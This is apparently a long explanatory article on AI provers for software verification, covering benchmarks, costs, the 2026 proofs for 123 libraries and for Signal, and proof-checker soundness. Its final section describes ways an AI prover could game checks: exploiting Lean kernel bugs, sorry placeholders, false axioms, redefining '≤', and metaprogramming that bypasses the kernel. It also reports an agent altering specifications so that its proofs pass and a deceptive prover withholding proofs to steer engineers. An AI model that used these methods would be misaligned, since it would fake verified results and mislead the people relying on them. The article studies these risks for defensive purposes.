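A function-level benchmark gives the prover one short program and a few statements to prove about it. Verifying a repository requires a proof of every obligation in it. If a prover succeeds on each of n obligations with independent probability q, it proves all of them with probability qⁿ. At q = 95%, that is 36% for 20 obligations and 0.6% for 100. A 50% chance of proving all 100 requires q = 99.3%. Real failures aren't independent, and a prover can use more computation on the remaining obligations, but even a small failure rate per obligation quickly lowers the chance of a complete proof as the number of obligations grows.

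The difference can be large on the Vero benchmark, which has 43 tasks from real repositories, with many obligations that share definitions and lemmas. CoCo-Prover completed 26 of the tasks (60%) with Gemini 3.5 Flash, while Google's coding agent completed three with the same model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was enough for CoCo-Prover to prove all of VERINA, but it completed only six Vero tasks. Yao and colleagues think agents become overwhelmed when they work on everything in a single context, while CoCo-Prover's graph lets it finish the work piece by piece.

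In many of these tests, the prover also gets help that a new project would lack. When researchers delete one proof from a finished library, they leave the surrounding definitions and earlier lemmas in place. Someone has already divided a large theorem into small ones, found the invariants and put the lemmas in a workable order. The success on Iris shows that an agent can fill in every proof in such a structure, but it is weaker evidence that the agent could have designed the structure. LemmaNet and CoCo-Prover do part of this design by inventing lemmas, but people supplied the specifications and, for LemmaNet, the loop invariants.

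### Proofs that models may have seen before

The proofs of seL4 and Iris have been public for years, so language models have probably seen many of them during training. A model might therefore recall a proof that it could not have found itself. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reports a partial check, in which the agent also proved 72 Iris lemmas that nobody had yet ported to Lean. But the agent could still have taken ideas from the published Rocq proofs of these lemmas.

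Some researchers check for memorisation by comparing AI-written proofs with the human versions. Zhang and colleagues found that 94% of AutoReal's successful proofs differed from the human ones. A study by He and colleagues found that similarity decreased as proofs got longer, whereas memorised proofs should stay similar at any length. These results make word-for-word copying unlikely, but a model can also memorise which lemma or case split solves a problem and then write the proof differently.

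Keeping whole parts of the project out of the training data is a stronger test. The prover of He and colleagues proved about 80% of the obligations in a validation set drawn at random from the same parts of seL4 as its training data, and about 70% on three parts it had not trained on. Some of the gap may be because those three parts are harder, since the benchmark's designers chose them for their complex dependencies.

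RAIN's developers tested it on Parcas, a Rocq project that first appeared online on 29 May 2026, five weeks after the release of the DeepSeek model they used. RAIN succeeded in 93% of its attempts, compared with 90% on the older projects. This result is the best evidence that memorised proofs do not explain most of RAIN's success, although Parcas may be easier and the model's training data surely included similar proofs.

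### What it would cost to prove seL4 again

Most of the cost of running an AI prover comes from input tokens. In one comparison, AoA used an average of 1.41 million tokens per obligation, of which 18,000 were output. Each time an agent calls a tool, it sends the model the whole conversation so far, and conventional agents make many calls to look up line numbers, errors and goals. AoA instead shows the model a tree with each goal next to the step that produced it, and lets the model edit the tree directly. On obligations that both agents could prove with GPT-5.5, Amazon's Isabelle agent made almost four times as many tool calls as AoA and cost about three times as much, even after Xu and colleagues adjusted for discounts on repeated text.

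To show why such savings matter, Xu and colleagues estimate the cost of proving seL4 with AI. They count about 70,000 proof goals in the current project and about 140,000 different ones over its whole history. At $12.60 per goal, the total is $0.9 million to $1.8 million. Both the goal counts and the cost per goal are open to question.

The price is probably too high. It is the average cost per problem of a simple agent called AxProverBase across several benchmarks. Yao and colleagues ran the same agent with newer models on three program verification benchmarks. On the problems that CoCo-Prover also solved, AxProverBase cost $0.39 to $3.45 per problem, depending on the model and the benchmark. At those prices, 70,000 goals would cost about $27,000 to $242,000. At the $4.10 per theorem that He and colleagues paid to run their search on seL4 with a commercial model, the total would be $287,000.

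The number of goals is also uncertain. The dataset that He and colleagues used contains 29,125 seL4 theorems, less than half of 70,000. If each theorem counts as one goal, the total at the original price is $367,000. The count of 140,000 includes every version of a goal that the developers later revised, and pricing each version separately assumes that no earlier proof can be reused.

On the other hand, an average price may not show how much the hardest goals cost. LemmaNet's proof phase cost $1.03 on average for the second set of C programs, but the median was only $0.37. Some agents for research mathematics cost close to $1,000 to run on a single problem. If 95% of 70,000 goals cost $0.50 each and the other 5% cost $50 each, the total would be about $208,000, and the hard goals would account for 84% of it.

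The estimate also assumes that the prover eventually succeeds on every goal and that someone has already written the goals. If both held, computing costs would not be much of an obstacle. Even $1.8 million is less than the roughly $3.1 million that the original kernel and its proof cost, and it would pay for a much larger body of proof.

### The obligations that still fail

Proof length remains the clearest predictor of failure. RAIN succeeded in 96% of its attempts when the human proof had at most 30 steps, but in only 52% when it had more. Given ten tries, though, it proved 9 of the 11 obligations with the longest human proofs. The five obligations it never proved all came from the Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem, which uses a compact, specialised style that the model apparently hadn't learned well.

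He and colleagues logged 5.4 million rejected steps from failed seL4 proofs. In 61% of cases, the model had cited a lemma, command or constant that did not exist in that context, and in another 18% the step did not fit the goal. Most of the failed searches got more than ten steps into the proof before running out of attempts, with goals left over that Sledgehammer couldn't prove either. AutoReal had particular trouble with the proof that connects seL4's executable specification to its C code, where it proved only 13 of 46 obligations.

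Some proof searches fail because the statement is false. He and colleagues found counterexamples in 23 of 241 failed searches. These statements had probably lost an assumption when they were extracted from seL4 for the benchmark.

Finishing a proof that a person has started is easier than writing a whole one. To simulate this, He and colleagues gave their prover the first part of each human proof and had it complete the rest. They estimate that the prover saved 71% of the expert's effort on average. This estimate is probably too high, because the average gives a one-line proof the same weight as a fifty-line one. The opening lines of a finished proof also reveal which approach works, and finding that approach may have taken most of the expert's time.

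In practitioners' own projects, such as the CertiRocq proof and Spiwack's logic solver, people still had to give the AI hints or correct the specification. Benchmarks that fix the statement in advance and count accepted proofs don't measure either kind of help.

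## The 2026 proofs for 123 open-source libraries and for Signal

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced proofs that programs built from 123 open-source libraries do not crash. In November, Google DeepMind published proofs about the encryption behind the messaging app Signal. Both projects used AI provers on compiled programs instead of single proof obligations. They are the best available test of the second premise, that AI can cheaply write proofs for programs that matter.

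### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Fuzzing means testing software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A developer writes a short program, the fuzz test, that takes a string of bytes and passes it to a library function. A tool called a fuzzer runs the test repeatedly with different bytes and reports any that cause a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source software, so many widely used libraries already have fuzz tests.

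Every fuzz test contains an unwritten specification, which is that the program should not crash whatever the bytes are. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the researchers made it a theorem of roughly this form:

> For every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally in the modelled environment, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

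A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory meant for it, which attackers can often use to take over a program. An assertion is a check the programmer wrote into the code. A fuzz test for a compression library might assert that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, and the theorem would then cover that property too.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

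A made-up example shows what a fuzzer can miss. This function reads a record whose first four bytes give its length, n:

```
read_record(data, size):
    if size < 8 then return error
    n := the 32-bit number in the first 4 bytes of data
    if n + 8 > size then return error
    copy n bytes, starting at data[8]
```

Suppose all the numbers have 32 bits, so sums wrap around at 2^32. If n is 2^32 − 8, n + 8 wraps around to 0, the second check passes, and the program tries to copy four billion bytes from a much smaller input. Only eight of the 2^32 possible values of n cause this, so picking values at random would take over 500 million tries on average to hit one. Real fuzzers do better because they try extreme values more often and track which code each input reaches, but they can still miss a bug that needs several unlikely values at once.

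A proof attempt exposes the mistake. The prover has to show that every copied byte lies inside the input, which means n + 8 ≤ size. The check guarantees this only for the wrapped sum, and nothing in the program rules out wrapping. Changing the check to "if n > size − 8" fixes the function, because size is at least 8 and the subtraction therefore cannot wrap. Passing the new check then implies n + 8 ≤ size.

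Because of the 64 MB limit, the theorem could also hold for a library with an overflow bug that only larger inputs trigger. For example, if a library reserved 16 bytes of memory for each byte of input and calculated the total in 32 bits, the total would wrap around only for inputs of 256 MB or more.

### Why the proofs are about machine code

Claude proved the theorems about machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design. The machine model describes what each instruction does. For example, "add a0, a1, a2" puts the sum of registers a1 and a2, modulo 2^64, into register a0, moves to the next instruction and changes nothing else.

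Working at this level removes the compiler from the trusted base, since the proof is about the compiler's output. Leip adds in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) that it reduces the modelling and lets one framework cover programs from many languages and compilers. It also spares developers from rewriting existing code in a language designed for verification, which the Russian news site OpenNET considers the approach's main advantage (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026).

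The drawback is that proofs about machine code are very long. Machine code has registers, addresses and jumps in place of variables, types and loops, so the prover has to work out what each region of memory holds and show that every write to one region leaves the others intact. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs for the 123 libraries total about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The 600,000-line proof is three times as long as the original seL4 proof, but it establishes a much weaker property.

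Most servers and desktop computers have x86 processors, which Leip considers notably harder to model than RISC-V. A proof about a library's RISC-V binary may not hold for its x86 binary, even though both come from the same source code. On Linux, for instance, C compilers normally treat the type "char" as a number from 0 to 255 on RISC-V and from −128 to 127 on x86. If a program stores the byte 200 in a char and uses it as a position in a table of 256 entries, the RISC-V version reads entry 200, but the x86 version reads entry −56, which is outside the table.

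This gap may close soon. A week after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 released a machine-checked proof covering the whole execution of an x86 Linux program. Leip, who announced it for Zellic, believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The project combined frontier models with guidance from human experts.

### What the 239 theorems cover

The theorems cover 239 entry points, about two per library. An entry point is where a fuzz test starts, and each theorem covers only the code that its test can reach. If a library can read and write image files but its only fuzz test reads them, the theorem doesn't cover bugs in the writing code. An application might also call the library's functions in an order or with options that the test never uses.

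The model also simplifies the environment. According to EconoTimes, it treats each program as a single-threaded file with all its library code built in, running on RISC-V with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux. Real applications often run several threads, and two threads that change the same list at once can cause a crash that a single-threaded proof would not rule out. OpenNET lists this among the remaining risks, along with code loaded while the program runs and malfunctioning hardware.

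Within those limits, the theorems still allow wrong answers. A function that returned an empty document for every JSON file would never crash, so it would meet its specification unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the result. A program that sent one user's data to another and then exited normally would too.

Claude could not prove some targets, and it proved others only after patching them. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes and the specifications of targets it could not prove, and has invited others to check the work. The 239 entry points are the successes from a larger set of attempts, so the number is not a success rate. The successes do show that AI provers can finish very long proofs.

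OpenNET reports that Claude also proved stronger properties of two other programs. One proof shows that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published standard for that compression format. In the other, Claude used Verus to prove that a new interpreter, written in Rust for a subset of Python, matches the behaviour of CPython, the language's standard implementation.

The researchers also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were all known edge cases. Such tests are useful even after a proof, because CPython has no official formal specification. A proof can only show that the new interpreter matches somebody's formal description of Python, and running CPython is the way to check that description.

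### Bugs that failed proofs revealed

According to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Anthropic notes that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. The comparison with fuzzing is unusually direct because the theorems came from the libraries' own fuzz tests. Both methods used the same entry points and expected behaviour, and the main difference was that a proof has to cover every input.

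A proof can fail because the program is wrong, the invariant is too weak, or the prover is not good enough. The clearest way to show that the program is wrong is to find an input that triggers the failure, such as n = 2^32 − 8 in the example above. If no such input exists, the prover has to find a stronger invariant or a better argument.

Other projects have found bugs in the same way. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used agents to verify parts of a widely used compression library. The work exposed undefined behaviour (an operation whose result the C standard does not define) when one of the decoders receives no input. The process was far from automatic, since the agents needed 1,595 sessions for the function lzma_decode and people kept control of the models and specifications throughout.

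Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case at the opposite extreme. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have the model Opus 5.5 formalise the company's toolkit for building AI agents, mostly in Lean. The model produced 16 sets of changes fixing bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of concurrent operations). Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, call this an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it does not establish that the code is correct.

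Verification is more worthwhile now that it finds bugs as well as producing proofs, because a developer who abandons a proof halfway can still fix the bugs found along the way.

### How DeepMind divided the work on Signal

The Signal protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. Cryptographers had already analysed its design mathematically, but a coding mistake can make a program insecure even if the design is sound. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proofs that connect security guarantees for a whole protocol to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation, libsignal. The proofs are about libsignal's machine code.

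Their system, AlphaProof Code, has four parts:

1. **Specification.** An agent writes specifications in Lean, with people guiding it and approving the result.
2. **Machine model.** A formal description in Lean defines the effect of each instruction in AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of ARM processors, which nearly all phones use.
3. **Proof.** A team of prover agents looks for proofs without human help.
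4. **Gatekeeping.** A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification.

Separating the first and third parts guards against a problem Spiwack met, in which an agent changed specifications to make its proofs pass. In AlphaProof Code, a prover agent gains nothing by proving an easier theorem, because the gatekeeper compares its work with the statement that people approved.

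The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and machine model, so people have to trust one line for every 250 that the kernel checks. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the length as "over three million lines", so the two texts probably count differently. A reviewer who could read 200 lines an hour would need 130 hours of careful reading to get through the trusted lines, but nobody could review 6.5 million lines by hand.

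### What the agents proved about Signal

The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. The first is PQXDH, the handshake in which two phones agree on a secret key, even if one is offline. PQXDH is designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. The second is the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing the key during the conversation.

In its simplest form, a ratchet computes each new key from the last one with a function H that is easy to compute and hard to reverse:

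k₁ = H(k₀), k₂ = H(k₁), k₃ = H(k₂), and so on.

The phones delete each key after use. An attacker who steals k₅ cannot work backwards to k₄, so earlier messages stay private, a property called forward secrecy. However, the attacker can compute k₆ and every later key. To prevent that, the phones regularly agree on a fresh secret s and mix it in, so that k₆ = H(k₅, s). An attacker who does not know s loses access to later messages. This is called post-compromise security. Signal's real ratchet is more complicated, partly because it combines conventional and post-quantum secrets.

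Chaudhuri and colleagues proved both properties, along with handshake secrecy (no outsider learns the key from the handshake) and authentication (each side knows whom it is talking to).

They used two standard kinds of cryptographic proof. Symbolic proofs assume that encryption is perfect, so the attacker can intercept, alter and forge messages but can read an encrypted one only with the key. Computational proofs treat the attacker as an algorithm with limited computing power and put an upper limit on its chance of success. They typically show how to turn any successful attack on the protocol into an attack on one of its building blocks, such as the function H. These proofs therefore assume that nobody can break the building blocks.

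The verified binary is a small test program built around libsignal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the program sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages but does not include the whole library. The proofs do not cover group chats, the Signal app or the phone's operating system, and someone who can read the phone's screen can still read the messages.

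The project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it examined, according to a WIRED report quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). The researchers also ran the system on older versions of Signal with vulnerabilities that developers had long since fixed. It identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not pass verification.

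The test on old versions is good evidence that the specifications are not too weak, because a very weak specification would have let the faulty versions pass. It is weaker evidence that they would catch unknown kinds of flaw, because the people who guided the specifications could have had the known flaws in mind, and the AI models may have read about those flaws during training.

### How the two projects differ

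Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". These projects are a good example:

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | One test program built around libsignal |
| Machine code | RISC-V | AArch64 |
| Main property | No crash on any input under 64 MB | Secrecy and authentication against an attacker |
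| Origin of the specification | Existing fuzz tests | An agent guided by people |
| Proof | About 180 million lines of Rocq | About 6.5 million lines of Lean |
| Duration | A few weeks | Four weeks |

DeepMind proved a much stronger property than Anthropic and Theorem, who proved that software does not crash. A version of libsignal that sent every message unencrypted could satisfy a no-crash theorem, but it would violate the Signal specification. Anthropic and Theorem could cover far more software because "does not crash" means nearly the same thing for every library.

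The stronger property also requires a larger trusted base. Both projects rely on a proof checker and a machine model. Beyond these, people relying on a no-crash theorem mainly have to trust that the model of Linux is right and that the fuzz test exercises the code they care about. For Signal, they must also trust the formal definitions of the attacker and of each security property, which only a cryptographer could properly check.

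Both projects took little human effort. Anthropic's post names fifteen people. Six weeks of full-time work by all of them would be 90 person-weeks, less than one per library. The DeepMind report has nine authors, and four weeks of full-time work by all of them would be 36 person-weeks, well under a person-year. By comparison, seL4 took 20 person-years. The figures for the two 2026 projects are rough upper estimates and exclude earlier work on tools and models that both teams could draw on.

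The method used for the libraries could extend to others that have fuzz tests with little extra human work, because they need almost no new specification. Verifying another protocol would take more human work. It could reuse DeepMind's model of AArch64, but people would have to help specify the new protocol and its security properties.

### What the projects imply about cost

By the formula from the first section, even free proofs would cut the cost of a second kernel like seL4 only to about a quarter. AI sped up one mid-sized project by a similar factor. Lean (2026) describes how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to help verify the checker that controls how programs share data in the programming language Move. The work took 27 working days and 39,000 lines of Lean, which was about four to five times faster than the estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs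 and handled the routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies.

AI can save more when it does more than write proofs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that agents cut the cost of verified security software by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. Faster proofs alone could save that much only if proofs had made up at least 95% of the original cost, but the agents also wrote the programs. Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of the specification work by reusing fuzz tests, and DeepMind gave part of it to an agent. All three cases reduced work that the formula treats as fixed.

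Rebuilding a verified program can also be quick when good proofs already exist. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents helped move the verified C compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The original took six person-years, but its developers had to design the compiler, its specification and the structure of the proof, all of which the agents could follow.

Verifying source code is sometimes easier than verifying machine code. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of cryptographic code in Rust. Their tool Aeneas translates the code into Lean, using Rust's strict memory rules to avoid most reasoning about pointers. Agents then wrote the proofs on their own. The resulting 237,000 lines of Lean, about 14 for each line of Rust, establish that the code computes the right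 results and does not crash. However, users have to trust the translation and the Rust compiler, which they would not have to do with a proof about machine code.

Human labour is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to proving that code won't crash, if the code already has fuzz tests. The Signal proof shows that a small team using AI can also prove a much stronger property in a month, if the team includes people who can judge the specification.

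## Whether a proof checker makes an untrusted prover safe to use

Nobody will read the millions of lines of proof about Signal and the open-source libraries. People rely on these proofs because a proof checker accepted them. That reliance depends on the third premise, that the checker makes the prover's reliability irrelevant. The premise holds up well when people have decided what statement is to be proved, but it also requires a checker that is right about every possible proof. Lean's checker did not meet that requirement in July 2026.

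### The argument from easy checking

The third premise needs the proof checker to have one property, known as soundness:

> For every statement S and every file P, if the checker accepts P as a proof of S, then S follows from the axioms.

The property holds regardless of who wrote P, whether a careful mathematician or a model trained to deceive. If the checker is sound, the worst either can do is fail to produce a valid proof and waste computing time.

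Soundness is a realistic aim because checking is much simpler than proving. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 2,021 takes some searching, but confirming that 43 × 47 = 2,021 takes one multiplication. A program that multiplies is also shorter and easier to get right than a good program for factoring. Likewise, people can examine a small kernel far more thoroughly than they can examine an AI model.

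The difficulty is that the checker must be right about every file. Suppose a bug makes it accept one faulty proof in a trillion. A prover that only makes accidental mistakes would almost never produce such a proof, so its accepted proofs would still be reliable in practice. But a prover that searches for the bug needs to find it only once to get a faulty proof accepted.

Training could unintentionally produce a prover that exploits bugs in the proof checker. A model rewarded for every accepted proof gets the same reward for exploiting a bug, and training then makes the exploit more likely. De Moura, in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, predicts that agents trained this way "will exploit every shortcut". In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, is less worried and has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. That is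 reassuring about current agents, though a successful exploit would be hard to notice. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the official Lean Language Reference, tells users to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious.

### The safety case for a narrow prover

A narrow prover, which only proves statements set by others, can influence people only through files that pass the checker. Lean can export a finished proof as a list of declarations with no code to run. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong by two formal methods practitioners, calls this file "a narrow, inert channel" between an attacker and the people checking the proof.

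The operators could narrow the channel further by deleting each proof after the check and passing on only the verdict. Each statement would then yield one bit, so a prover that worked on a thousand statements would send out 125 bytes.

Those bits could still do some harm. If engineers submit two versions of a program and adopt whichever gets a proof, a deceptive prover can steer them towards one by failing to prove the other. They can reduce this risk by submitting only versions they would be content to use.

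Few software projects would want to delete their proofs, because the proofs are needed when the code changes. An agent that repairs an old proof reads text that another model wrote, which widens the channel again. Operators also have to confine the prover while it works, because it is usually a general-purpose model with access to a computer.

### The Lean soundness bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, both accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

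Anything follows from a contradiction. If 0 = 1, for example, then 500 = 500 × 1 = 500 × 0 = 0, so a motor speed of 500 is within a limit of 100.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type defined by the ways to build its values. A tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees is a nested one. The kernel replaces the nested part with a simpler auxiliary type. If the nested part had a parameter that none of its contents mentioned, the parameter dropped out at this step and the kernel never checked it. A malformed term in that position could make the kernel accept a contradiction.

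This was a programming mistake and did not show a flaw in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger it, because the software that prepares source code for the kernel checks the parameter. The file had to use metaprogramming, Lean code that runs while Lean processes a file, to send the faulty definition straight to the kernel. The bug therefore gives little reason to doubt proofs people wrote in good faith, but a million lines of AI-written Lean could contain such code without anyone noticing.

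Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura rejects the idea because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly. He concludes that the kernel has to catch bad definitions by itself.

Nanoda did check the parameter that Lean's kernel missed, but an unrelated bug made the old version wrongly accept the term that the file put there. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its code for these types was ported from Lean's.

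Human reviewers caught the false disproof. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used it "cheekily" to help launch a company, and anyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, could find the cheating.

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found another kernel bug, which Lean's developers fixed on 22 July. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then found several more with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. Ordinary testing tends to miss such bugs because, as *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains, they usually occur in cases that the developer never thought of, and so never tested.

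### False proofs that need no kernel bug

A file can also look like a valid proof without being one, even when the kernel works perfectly. Lean's placeholder "sorry", like "admit()" in Verus, lets a developer postpone a proof. The editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem even if an earlier theorem it relies on still has a placeholder. A file can also declare extra axioms, and a false axiom can be used to prove anything.

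An axiom audit finds both placeholders and new axioms in a proof. Lean's "#print axioms" command lists everything a theorem assumes, directly or through other theorems. Most proofs need at most three standard axioms, so either would stand out.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a function for extracting part of a text whose compiled version did not match its logical definition. When asked for a position far beyond the end of the text, the function should have returned an empty text by its definition, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean lets a proof run compiled code and rely on the answer, so the firm could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that, Fermat's Last Theorem. The editor displayed its check marks, but the audit listed a fourth axiom, which assumes that the compiled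 code can be trusted.

A prover could also change what the statement means. The specification of clamp requires lo ≤ result ≤ hi. If a file redefines "≤" as a relation that always holds, the theorem looks the same but is trivially true. A file can even change how Lean parses the word "theorem".

Finally, the tools around the kernel may skip the check. Lean has a debugging option that turns off the kernel, and it has low-level functions that add theorems without checking them. Building a Lean project also runs code from the project, which could tamper with Lean itself. Axiom, which develops AI provers, warns in its documentation that its quick check, *verify_proof*, trusts the Lean environment, and that a creative adversary could use metaprogramming to make an invalid proof look valid.

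### Comparator and the frozen statement file

Lean's developers built a tool called comparator for proofs from people or AI systems that users don't trust. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes how it works:

1. A person writes the statement in a challenge file, which the prover cannot change, and lists the permitted axioms.
2. Comparator builds the prover's file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the file's code can do, and exports the result as data.
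3. It compares the proved statement with the one in the challenge file, including every definition that the statement uses. A redefined "≤" would fail here.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, through nanoda as well.

It is unsafe for the user to build the prover's file beforehand, because its code could alter the challenge file. In the benchmark *lean-eval*, for instance, solvers write their proofs in separate files and do not change the statement or settings.

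| Check | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Unfinished steps in the theorem itself | Placeholders in earlier theorems, extra axioms |
| Axiom audit | Placeholders, extra axioms, reliance on compiled code | Theorems added without a check |
| Rechecking the compiled files | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | Altered definitions, tampering during the build |
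| Comparator | Altered definitions, most tampering | Kernel bugs, sandbox escapes |
| Comparator with a second kernel | Bugs in only one kernel | Separate bugs in both, sandbox escapes |

None of these checks can tell whether the person who wrote the challenge file stated the right thing.

Comparator did not catch the July bug, according to *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's release note for the fix. The note urges users who might face malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

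### Whether more checkers help

Lawrence Paulson, who helped create Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers help. He writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knows of no case where one caught a soundness error that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel. The exported proofs that these checkers need also use a lot of memory. Paulson would rather keep the kernel small. Isabelle and the HOL systems derive inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the code that does this can't produce a contradiction. Lean builds inductive types into its kernel, which is where the July bug was.

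Two days later, de Moura's postmortem gave evidence on the other side. Nanoda caught all the further bugs Selsam had found, and Lean's release notes confirm that some of the summer's bugs would have got past comparator without an external checker. People went looking for these bugs, so they don't quite answer Paulson's point about real proofs. But they show that a second kernel makes an attacker's job harder. Kumar's file needed two unrelated bugs, one of which was already fixed.

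Lean's developers have since verified a checker. Claude, closely supervised by Breitner, wrote con-leche, a Lean kernel, and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. De Moura reports that con-leche checks Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library in about 100 seconds. It comes with a Rust version, con-ron, because a bug in Lean's compiler could undermine con-leche, and Rust's compiler is unlikely to have a matching bug. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

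This is somewhat circular, since an AI wrote the proof about con-leche and Lean's official kernel checked it. But the proof would be invalid only if the official kernel had wrongly accepted this particular proof. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Few users need to worry about it, because a contradiction in the logic would also be a problem for much of mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, supports this by citing work from 1997 that shows how to translate between set theory and a type theory close to Lean's.

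Proof size is a more practical worry. De Moura says rechecking with external kernels doesn't yet scale to the largest Lean projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. The proofs about the 123 libraries are even longer. They are also written in Rocq, so comparator and the new Lean kernels don't apply to them. Paulson notes that Rocq's kernel has had soundness bugs too.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* ends with a $256 bet between its two authors, Max and Thomas. Max is betting that within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof will pass comparator and take experienced Lean programmers at least 48 hours to expose. Both expect more soundness bugs and more cheating by models, but Thomas thinks exploits break easily. For example, writing out Kumar's faulty definition as ordinary source code immediately produces an error. Thomas seems right about small exploits, but a file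 of 100 million lines has many more places to hide one.

### Buzzard's four questions

In the November 2026 post on Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks what people should check before they believe that an AI-written Lean file proves a theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes the four questions:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
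3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Comparator and a second kernel deal with most of the last three if the computer running them is powerful enough. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores.

The first question needs a person to answer it, and asking it revealed far more problems than asking the others. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code. In about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily assume so. The 26 Lean files on Artificial Wasteland, a website that an AI model writes, were checked using the same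 questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

Even an expert may struggle to answer the first question. An AI system recently proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully.

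In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman objects to relying on the checker at all. Friedman believes results verified in Lean but considers this an appeal to authority, and wants mathematicians to convince themselves. The objection matters less for software. People who use a motor controller want the motor's speed to stay within its limits, and few need to understand why it does.

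### Who writes the code and the specification

So far the prover wrote only proofs. AI systems increasingly write the program too, and sometimes the specification, and the same accepted proof then guarantees less:

| AI writes | People write or approve | What an accepted proof guarantees | Where the AI can still do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Code and specification | The people's code meets the people's specification | By withholding proofs |
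| Proof and code | Specification | The AI's code meets the people's specification | In anything the specification leaves open |
| Proof, code and specification | Nothing formal | The AI's code meets the AI's specification | Anywhere |

When AI writes only the proof, the safety case for narrow provers fully applies. The program existed before the prover started, so the prover can't add a flaw to it.

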